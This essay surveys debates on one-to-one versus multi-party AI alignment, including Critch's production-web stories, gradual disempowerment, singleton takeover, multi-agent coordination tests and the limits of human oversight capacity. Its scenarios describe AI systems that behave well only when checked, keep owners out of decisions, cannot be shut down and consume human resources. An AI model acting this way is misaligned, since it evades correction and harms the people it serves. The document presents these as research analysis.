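A researcher can expect powerful AI systems to multiply and still choose to study them one at a time. Critch and Krueger see why this is tempting. Any human extinction caused by AI could be described as a case where the system "did not do what humans would have wanted", and in 2020 it was still hard in many areas to make an AI system do what even one person wanted. Some of the more specific reasons researchers have given support working on one-to-one alignment first, while others, if correct, support not working on the many-party problems.

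### One-to-one alignment comes first

A team of AI systems is unlikely to serve its owner well if each member may be pursuing something else, and Critch and Krueger accept that the other kinds of delegation depend on solving the simplest one, one-to-one alignment. Some tools for groups also rely on it. For example, an AI system that helps two companies draft a contract within limits set by a regulator has to be able to follow what each of the three wants before it can find terms that suit them all.

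Another argument is about urgency. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) uses "alignment" only for intent alignment, in which an AI system tries to do what its operator, H, wants. He gave much the same definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He writes that a broader definition would be defensible but would bring in problems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. His examples of such problems are honest mistakes, like buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, not conflicts among AI systems. But the same argument could apply to any problem that is less urgent and needs different techniques.

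Critch replies with a historical parallel in the 2020 essay on research areas. Most researchers who made AI more capable also saw their work as a step towards safe and useful products, but many later felt that the field had not looked far enough ahead. In 2011, after thinking about a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, Critch came to believe that deep learning would probably take off and, contrary to Ng's opinion, require a lot of alignment work. AI researchers at the time said it was "too soon to think about" alignment. By 2020, Critch thought many alignment researchers were taking the same attitude to the problems that would follow their own success.

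The parallel shows that a field can keep putting off its next step, but not that anyone could make progress on that step early. Some early progress seems possible, though. For example, researchers trained two programs to play Pong together without waiting for a solution to one-to-one alignment.

Success with single systems also doesn't guarantee success with several. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that even capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. The traveller's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory, shows how this can happen. Two agents, each working for a different user, name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each user gets that many pounds. If they differ, both users get the lower number, but the user whose agent named it gets £2 more and the other gets £2 less.

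The two payments never differ by more than £4, and both users want the lower number to be high. But if one agent names 100, the other does best by naming 99, which pays £101. Against 99 the best choice is 98, and so on down to 2. Only when both agents name 2 can neither gain by changing its number, so each user gets £2 instead of £100. Raising the top number to a million doesn't change this. People who play such games often name high numbers anyway. Two agents that could make a binding agreement would both name the top number, but aligning each agent with its own user doesn't create that agreement.

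One-to-one alignment can itself add a danger, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this. They think good governance is especially important for preventing such misuse, along with technical work on robustness and AI control.

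### The goal is clearer with one person

Researchers make faster progress when they can say what counts as success. An assistant has at least a rough target when it serves one user, but not when it serves a thousand who disagree. Critch and Krueger face this difficulty too, and decline to define AI that benefits all of humanity, partly because individual preferences are "ill-defined, plastic, and not in universal agreement".

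But if individual preferences are ill-defined, the one-person case isn't so clear either. Christiano calls his own definition of alignment "extremely imprecise". One difficulty is what it means for a machine to try to do something. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but people aren't trying to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, a finished system may not pursue the objective its developers used in training. Christiano finds "what H wants" even more problematic, and he counts working out its meaning as part of the alignment problem. Alignment researchers have been willing to start from a vague goal and refine it, and they could do the same for groups.

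The argument is also limited to cases with several stakeholders. If several AI systems serve one owner, a shared reward can express the goal as precisely as a reward for one system does.

When there are several stakeholders, Critch and Krueger suggest starting from what nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as extinction. They think this agreement could be useful in practice. A committee from several institutions can pool its knowledge, which makes it less likely to take a terrible risk by accident. It also has reason to give more weight to aims that all its members share, such as survival, than to an aim only one of them has.

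This gives researchers something definite to work on, but it is much less than a goal for AI that serves everyone. Even a committee whose members all want to avoid extinction can disagree about whether a particular system is likely to cause it. Critch and Krueger add that committees also have faults, such as groupthink, in which members adjust their beliefs to fit the prevailing view.

### The first very powerful system might settle the outcome

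Suppose one AI system became so capable that it, or the people directing it, could stop anyone from building a rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. In such a world, the alignment of that one system would matter more than anything else, and problems involving many AIs would arise only if the decision-maker allowed other systems to exist.

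This reason holds only if the leading developer's advantage grows faster than rivals can copy it. It would fail if each increase in spending and research effort brought a similar increase in ability, because the second-best developer would then have a system nearly as good as the best. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on a similar assumption in its plan, that ability will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

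But the same paper says it is plausible that AI systems will take over AI research and set off a runaway acceleration, and it assumes no limit on how much progress could happen in a month. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, at least until rivals automated their research too. So progress could be smooth and still leave one developer far ahead, even though the leading companies were close together in 2026.

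In 2021 Critch put the chance of a single power taking over the world this century at no more than about 3 per cent. He gave a chance of at least 10 per cent to a different path to extinction, in which two or more competing cultures each gradually gave up control over its AI. These were personal estimates, and someone who expects a sudden acceleration would reasonably give different ones.

Even a singleton would leave some problems involving many parties. Billions of people would have an interest in what the system did, so its builders would need a fair way to combine those people's wishes, or at least a secure way to decide who could give it orders. This is multi/single delegation with higher stakes. One-to-one alignment would still matter without a singleton, because in a world of many powerful systems, each could turn against its owner.

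### Institutions, or aligned AI systems, can handle coordination

Christiano gave another reason in a written exchange with Critch about the 2020 essay. He agreed that many important problems would remain after alignment, and he considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do. But he expected that most of that work would not look like AI research, and he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He thought reasonably well-aligned AI systems would face coordination problems very similar to those people face now. He therefore expected more from improving how existing institutions coordinate than from research on multi-agent learning or computational social choice.

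Companies that make medical diagnostic equipment have to document how they develop and test it, regulators can audit those records, and a product that fails can't go on sale. Governments could impose the same duties on AI developers without waiting for any scientific advance.

Carl Shulman, who has written on AI risk since at least 2010, argued that technical work on cooperation could wait until AI systems are both aligned and smart, because they could then do the research on multi-agent learning themselves. He thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the humans who develop AI. One extension of the argument is that an owner whose AI system is loyal but poor at cooperating could ask it to design a more cooperative successor, and would have a reason to do so if other owners might do the same. Separately, Shulman believed that one-to-one alignment would remove most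 of the risk.

Critch answered that law depends on technology. A legislature is less likely to require something that companies can plausibly call impossible, and that is harder to claim when the necessary method is one year of research away than when it is ten. Auditors can already inspect a developer's paperwork, but enforcing a law against collusion between two airlines' pricing agents would require a way to detect it, and finding one may take technical research.

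He called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of collective choice to future AI systems. People who had not studied those questions would find it hard to tell whether the systems' answers were reasonable. He also expected events to move too quickly for humans to monitor, so society would need automated forms of government as well as better human ones.

Christiano and Critch disagreed more about who should work on coordination than about whether it matters. Christiano said he was not arguing for putting all hopes on alignment. He wanted to know which risks technical research on many-party delegation could reduce. That is a fair question, because it is not obvious that a new theory of voting would have prevented any recent failure of governments to coordinate. Shulman's argument depends more on timing, since it works only if trustworthy and capable AI researchers arrive before the coordination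 problems they are supposed to solve.

### A fleet with one owner can count as one agent

When one person owns a hundred AI systems and gives them all the same goal, it is natural to ask only whether the group as a whole serves its owner, and to treat how the systems divide the work as an engineering detail. This is a good approximation when the systems can share everything they know, because they can then act on one plan.

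Critch and Krueger object that this hides the question of how much freedom to give each unit. Their objection matters when the units can't share all their information. Suppose the traveller's cheap flight to Lisbon is equally likely to be on Saturday or Sunday, and only the flight agent can see which. The hotel agent has to book a stay that starts on the day she lands. The trip is worth 140 to her with a cheap flight, 100 with an expensive one and nothing if the dates don't match.

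| Arrangement | Average value of the trip |
|---|---|
| One program sees everything and books both | 140 |
| Two agents, no messages; both always book Saturday | 120 |
| Two agents, no messages; one takes the cheap flight and the other guesses the day | 70 |

The traveller does worst in the last arrangement, even though the flight agent gets the best fares there. Someone who treated the pair as one agent would see the poor results but might miss the remedy, which is a rule or a message between the two agents.

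In the standard theory used by economists and computer scientists, a single rational decision-maker acts to maximise the expected value of the outcome. Critch and Krueger ask whether researchers could develop a similar theory for a team. They think it would need to add at least the messages that agents send each other and norms that restrict each agent's actions for the group's benefit, such as "Always book Saturday".

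### Developers train and release single models

The most practical reason is that a developer can change its own model much more easily than it can change the world around it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it favours measures that developers can quickly add to their current training methods. It leaves aside structural risks, those with no single party at fault, because each one often needs its own approach and often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. According to a footnote, most harms from failures of multi/multi alignment would be structural risks.

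By the paper's definition, better alignment of a single model is not enough to prevent such harms. The paper adds that alignment methods could still help, because a developer that can train a model towards any target can also train it to follow a regulator's loosely worded rule.

But developers can also train a team of models together and then let its members act separately, a method Critch and Krueger describe. Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2016) treated a team of agents as one large neural network with only narrow channels between its parts. On four tasks, this team did better than both a version with no communication and a version with unrestricted communication.

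This approach works when one company controls all the agents. It is much harder to use when the agents belong to competitors, because no one can train them together. In that situation, Critch advises building each system both to serve its user and to fit into society, for example by making it easy for outsiders to see what it is doing and whether it is fair. A single developer can do some of this, although competitors may gain by not doing it.

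### Order of work or grounds for neglect

Only some of these reasons could justify leaving the many-party problems alone. If a singleton were coming, most many-AI problems would disappear, and if a fleet could share all its information, single/multi delegation would largely reduce to the one-to-one case. Researchers can at least partly check the facts behind both arguments, whereas Shulman's case for waiting depends on a forecast of what aligned AI systems will be able to do, and when.

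The other reasons justify doing the work in a certain order or dividing it up. It is sensible to solve the simplest case first and to ask developers to fix what they control. Under Christiano's argument about institutions, other people have to take up the remaining problems. The lack of a clear goal for many stakeholders is a reason to begin with a modest one, such as avoiding disasters.

Researchers who plan to study one-to-one alignment first also have to consider when to start the later work. Critch and Krueger expect that society may need solutions for many people and many AI systems "in short order" after one-to-one alignment succeeds. If society needs those solutions two years after that point and they take ten years to develop, researchers have to start on them eight years before one-to-one alignment succeeds.

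## Whether aligning each AI with its user would prevent catastrophe

Starting early on the many-party problems makes sense only if one-to-one alignment would leave serious dangers in place, and Critch believed it would. In his November 2020 essay on research areas, he called contributions to AI alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety", where existential safety means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He rated preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, mainly because companies already have strong reasons to build AI systems that understand what people want.

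Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied by distinguishing progress in capability from progress in two kinds of alignment. "Atomic" alignment aligns one AI system with one user, and "social" alignment aligns all AI systems together with society as a whole. If atomic alignment falls behind capability, the most powerful systems serve nobody. If atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't, a small group may use its aligned systems to take absolute power, or rival groups may go to war. If both keep up, society benefits. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus and asked for more detailed arguments.

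Critch answered in March 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

### The production web

The main story runs as follows:

1. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a firm's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
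2. Firms that automate slowly fall behind, so almost every industry automates, sometimes up to the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they close deals faster. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.
4. One firm builds software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years machines replace almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
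5. The web sells people a wealth of very cheap goods. Its firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a trail to follow. Lawyers struggle to show that consumers have suffered any harm.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down.
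7. The companies do less and less for people. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports from the automated firms. Countries with looser rules attract those firms and boom, until stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A much faster version begins with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency. They give people free houses, cars and yachts, which discourages calls for regulation.

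Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

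In the production web, the process is competition to produce more. Faster firms take business from slower ones, so automation continues even if one firm hesitates. Correcting or shutting down a single AI system may therefore achieve little, because a competitor's system will do the same job. Critch thinks two remedies are arguably necessary. One is to give all the agents a strong preference against pushing humans aside. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He notes that some processes of this kind are useful, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

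The stories assume that competition is very strong. A reader who otherwise admired them objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation. Both would slow the process but not necessarily stop it.

### Whether the AI systems in the story are aligned

Kosoy and Christiano thought the production web was an ordinary case of misalignment. Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training on business practices. Christiano took this to mean that the firms were misaligned. He argued that a firm that served its shareholders would also automate, trade with the web and produce as much as it could, but would then use the proceeds for their benefit. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it did to build factories. Long before that, he thought, its automated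 chief executive would have explained the danger to the board.

Critch replied that the board would already have given up most of those meetings. The automated chief executive follows its instructions throughout. At first, it checks in regularly and the board corrects its course. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes such agreements between competitors harder.

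Christiano still considered it misaligned. It behaves well only when someone can check, and it knows its actions will lead to its owner's death. He considered such a system a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because tiny shortfalls matter when repeated, as in his million-operations calculation. In the production web, each board accepts a slightly less aligned company in exchange for speed, and the losses add up. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but answered that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the systems are misaligned. He considered them misaligned because they know of actions that would be much better for their owners and don't take them.

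A participant in the discussion tried to make Critch's point precise by imagining two AI systems that each give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. If the only stable outcome between them is a ruthless struggle for resources, they could make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is mostly aligned. The participant doubted this would happen, since systems so bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

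Christiano and Critch disagree partly about how good alignment has to be before people call it solved. Christiano's standard requires a system to stay loyal when its owner isn't looking. Critch expected companies to release systems that met a lower standard, reliable enough to keep each owner ahead of its competitors. Both could be right, since alignment that met Christiano's standard might prevent the production web, but companies might release their systems before reaching it.

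Another participant suggested that the dispute depended on how much work a check-in takes. The chief executive was only slightly misaligned if a small team can correct it in a couple of days. Christiano's description fits better if correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought that the story needed both poor alignment and poor coordination, and that greatly reducing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed, which was a substantial concession because it means that good enough one-to-one alignment would prevent the production web. They still disagreed about where an extra researcher would do more good. Shah guessed alignment, while Critch favoured cooperation between companies and countries, because technology companies would pay for alignment anyway.

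### What it costs to keep humans in charge

Loyal AI systems could still lose to rivals if looking after people made them slower or poorer. Christiano thought this disadvantage was very small. In his example, people invest 99 per cent of their income on average, but one owner invests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall "by about half" by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

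A simple model gives a smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income invested, then

growth of the owner's wealth = 10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

share remaining = 6,900 / 10,000 = 69 per cent

The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold for the share to fall by half. The 5 per cent the owner spends would be about 345 times their whole original income. The correction therefore strengthens Christiano's point that people can live well without losing much influence.

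However, the result depends heavily on how much the owner saves. Christiano put the world's current savings rate at about 25 per cent. The table applies the same model to several savings rates for the owner, while everyone else still invests 99 per cent.

| Income the owner invests | Growth of the owner's wealth | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
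| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

An owner who went on saving at today's rate would become ten times richer and lose almost all influence.

The model also assumes that everyone's investments earn the same return. In Critch's argument they don't, because check-ins slow a company down, which is why his boards drop them. If a careful company's growth rate is a tenth lower than the economy's, it keeps 40 per cent of its original share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If it grows half as fast as the economy, it keeps 1 per cent. So the savings example shows that people who spend a little needn't lose to people who spend almost nothing, but it doesn't show that careful companies can keep up with reckless ones. Christiano answered that such slowdowns come mainly from imperfect alignment. A board that can trust its chief executive doesn't need to keep interrupting, so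 alignment research would be the easiest way to reduce how much care slows a company down.

Critch also applied the idea to whole cultures. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but in one of them a group arises that cares only about efficiency. That culture pulls ahead, and the other copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders of either. Christiano asked why the efficient group would win, given that people who care about human welfare can invest for the future too. Critch replied that such people would often do this by funding or copying the efficient firms, which would cooperate easily because they share a simple goal. Christiano doubted that the firms would cooperate, and the two did not settle the point. He said that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose ground to one that sold them.

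### Whether a warning would be enough

Shulman disagreed because he expected governments to act if their AI advisers honestly warned them that everyone, including themselves, was about to die. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced about two-fifths of the world's output in 2021. These powers are few enough to bargain and strong enough to accept the losses from slowing down. They regulate companies and have invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than the threat of extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would "eliminate a supermajority of the risk".

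He made an exception for the possibility that AI would let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Developers now copy leading models so quickly that this exception matters more than it seemed to in 2021.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to give up control of their AI. Critch's own odds were at least 10 per cent for extinction through such a race, and about 3 per cent at most for a takeover by a single power. He gave these odds in 2021, before ChatGPT and the competition that followed it. Both were significantly lower than he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge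 risks, even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

Another participant proposed a counterexample drawn from Critch's "flash war" story. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. The result is the same if human officers make the final decision based on false information.

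In the adapted version, the AI systems mostly try to do what their leaders want. The leaders hand over military decisions because they wrongly believe the systems are excellent strategists. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, and the leaders agree. Something sets off the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to step in. All of this happens without anyone knowingly taking an enormous risk or any system betraying its owner.

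Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems, since an AI system powerful enough to be given that role should also be able to forecast the danger. The other participant replied that leaders might see their systems succeed at many other tasks and assume they were good at this one too. And if leaders could judge a system's skill in a conflict, that might be because researchers had already studied how AI systems cooperate and fight.

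The systems in this story have intent alignment but lack impact alignment, like the assistant that picks a failing bank because its list is out of date. The example therefore shows that good intentions are not enough, but not that AI systems that are both loyal and good at forecasting would still cause a catastrophe. Forecasting may be especially hard here, though, because there is no record of past wars between AI-run armies to learn from.

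### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Krueger, Critch's co-author on the 2020 report, extended the argument beyond companies. The paper starts from the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. Another is that the systems can't run without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more.

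In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. Governments need taxes, soldiers and willing cooperation, which gives them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. Even harmful ideologies have depended on enough people staying alive to spread them.

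If AI replaces human work and thought, all these reasons become weaker, even if no AI system seeks power. For example, a government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to care what workers want. Weakness in one area also makes the others harder to repair. Voters could pass laws to protect human jobs, but companies that have grown rich by replacing workers could spend their money to change the laws and public opinion.

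Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over what the economy does, like the owner in the table who saves 25 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

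The paper's historical evidence, such as the link between mass armies and political rights, suggests that dependence on people has helped make governments responsive. It can't show how quickly governments would change if that dependence ended, since no society has yet managed without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of slow decline, groups the paper with work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water.

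### Which people would keep power

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. It predicts that AI will be fairly decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances, since people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek for very small sums. Wide ownership would help replace lost wages. But cheap copying also creates more competitors, and competition pushes firms to remove people.

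*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. It also suggests that society could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. But voters can correct a slow decline only if they still have enough influence when they notice it.

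In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued, much like Christiano, that shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their power, so they would ask their AI advisers how a change would affect that power before agreeing to it. A defender of the paper answered with a model of two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that if only the stronger team survives, Team A will win and its humans will no longer be in power.

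The critic replied that if alignment is solved, Team B's AI can seek power in the same way as Team A's and still let its humans decide how to use the results. If alignment isn't solved, the cost is large. Suppose each team is equally likely to begin ahead, by up to three months, and every lead within that range is equally likely. Team B starts with a one-in-two chance of winning. If it pauses for a month to work on alignment, it wins only if it began more than a month ahead, a chance of one in three. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the chance that Team B wins with humans in charge is

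1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

The critic considered this a one-time cost of unsolved alignment, which is a different problem from gradual disempowerment. The defender expected the cost to recur, because even a perfectly aligned system needs expensive checks before anyone has good reason to trust it, and rivals who skip the checks will keep gaining ground.

The critic also pictured AI systems that represent individual people. Defenders of the paper replied that companies and governments deploy most AI, and that even a prime minister or chief executive often serves the institution as much as directs it. Since Critch and Krueger allow a well-organised institution to count as one stakeholder, an AI system could be perfectly aligned with a ministry and still help it ignore the public.

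The critic did not claim that alignment would protect everyone's influence. Most people might lose their jobs and much of their say, while a few kept control and supported the rest. This resembles Kosoy's second outcome, in which alignment succeeds for a minority. The critic estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1 per cent of world output, so keeping people alive would be cheap. Loyal AI therefore offers better protection against extinction than against most people's loss of power, which Kulveit and colleagues would also count as a catastrophe.

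### Evidence from groups of AI agents

By late 2026, researchers had some experimental evidence as well as these stories. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a group. It cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its Claude models. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. In another study, De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity can push a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each would take by default.

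*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that none of the studies it cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Christiano could therefore repeat his 2021 answer that a group that behaves badly may consist of agents that were not good enough to begin with. De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position, whether or not that serves a user.

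A clearer example in the same paper involves public consultations. Governments can read the comments they receive partly because comments take time to write. If thousands of people each ask a loyal assistant to send detailed comments, officials may be unable to read them all, even though every assistant did what its user wanted. One-to-one alignment would then have failed to protect an institution, but this is far from a catastrophe, and officials could change how they accept comments. To test the larger claim, researchers would need agents that reliably serve their users when nobody is checking, and would then have to study what happens when those users compete.

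## One overseer delegating to many AI agents

When all the agents work for one person, users no longer compete, but the agents still have to work together. Critch and Krueger argue that instructing N agents is a different problem from instructing one agent N times, because each agent may understand its own task perfectly and still interfere with the others. They suggest that it could help to have a separate coordinator that only exchanges messages with the other agents and takes no actions in the world.

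### A decision problem with several decision-makers

The Dec-POMDP, a model in which separate agents act on their own observations and share one reward, makes the difference precise. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give each agent a local policy, a rule that picks its next action from its observations so far. The aim is to find the combination of local policies, called the joint policy, with the highest expected total reward. With one agent, this is the ordinary problem of choosing actions while seeing only part of the world. With more agents, the best rule for each one depends on the rules the others follow, so nobody can find the best rules one agent at a time.

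*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) applies the model to teams of language models, where an observation is usually a prompt and an action is a response.

A small game shows how two agents can each act sensibly and still fail together. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game called Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from the other player, Bob. Alice can switch a light on or off for Bob to see, without penalty. She can also remove the wall, which loses the players 5 points, or end the game. Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess. Both players receive the same score, and they can't agree on a code beforehand.

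| What happens | Shared score |
|---|---|
| Alice uses the light and Bob reads it as she meant it | 10 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal | 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob reads it the opposite way | −10 |

If Bob is as likely to read the light one way as the other, the players score (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average when Alice uses the light and Bob guesses. Removing the wall is therefore the best choice for players without a code. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither code was better, but decided that "on" would usually mean the cat, and used the light. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog, and guessed wrong. They would have earned 10 points if both had used the same code.

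A single owner can run into this problem, because some coding tools already combine agents from different developers. Using copies of one model doesn't reliably solve it. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, at first removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that Bob was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Gemini 3 Pro did better with its own copies because it always used the same code.

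More capable models were not consistently better at this. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues then put the same written principles for coordinating with an unknown partner in every agent's prompt, and the agents consistently chose the safe 5 points. This remedy is easier for one owner, who can give every agent the same instructions, than for strangers whose agents meet.

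Bernstein and colleagues also worked out how much harder it is to plan for a team. When one agent sees the whole state, the time needed to compute a best plan grows as a polynomial of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. When the agent sees only part of the state, the known exact methods can take exponential time. When two or more agents see different things, no polynomial-time method can exist, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

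The proof turns a floor-tiling puzzle into a team problem. Each of two agents sees one square of an enormous grid and has to name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other sees. They lose a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit together, or if both see the same square and name different tiles. To be sure of never losing a point, both need the same correct plan for the whole grid, and finding one is extremely hard.

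These are worst cases, and in practice a team of agents only needs a good enough plan. The problem is also easier when agents can share what they see.

### How many agents one person can supervise

This model leaves out the overseer's time. Researchers who study how people work with robots account for it with "fan-out", the number of machines one person can run at once. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) calculates this number by dividing the time a robot keeps making progress after a command by the time a person must spend on the robot. A driver has to steer for almost as long as a car is moving, so the fan-out of a car is about one. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

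Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, discuss a version for people who supervise drones. Neglect time, NT, is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops too far. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person then needs to put it right. The formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent works well for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. One person can run 30/5 + 1 = 7 such agents, where the extra one is the agent the person is dealing with while the others run. To do this, the person has to move from one agent to the next without a break. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four agents would keep the person busy 57 per cent of the time and five would do so 71 per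 cent of the time, so four is more realistic.

The formula also assumes that the person responds at once. In practice, an agent may have to wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, each operator supervised four drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators didn't notice when a drone needed help. Predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper limit and don't expect it to predict exactly how many machines someone can run.

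The table applies the formula to software agents.

| Time an agent can work alone | Time for each check | Average wait | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | none | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 8 hours | 5 minutes | none | 97 |
| 8 hours | 1 hour | none | 9 |
| 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 5 |

An agent that can work alone for longer saves the overseer time only if the checks stay short. A day's worth of code usually takes longer to review than half an hour's worth. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to rise with the number of machines. Before solving a problem, the person has to decide which machine to look at next and remember what it was doing. In Olsen and Wood's videotapes, users often gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

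The formula assumes that the machines are independent. Five minutes with each agent may be enough to find a fault in that agent's work but not to notice that two agents are using opposite codes.

Some teams are already far too large for one person to check in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's report *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. One person working all 88 hours without sleep could have given each agent about 32 seconds. If each check took five minutes, each agent would work alone for nearly five weeks between checks.

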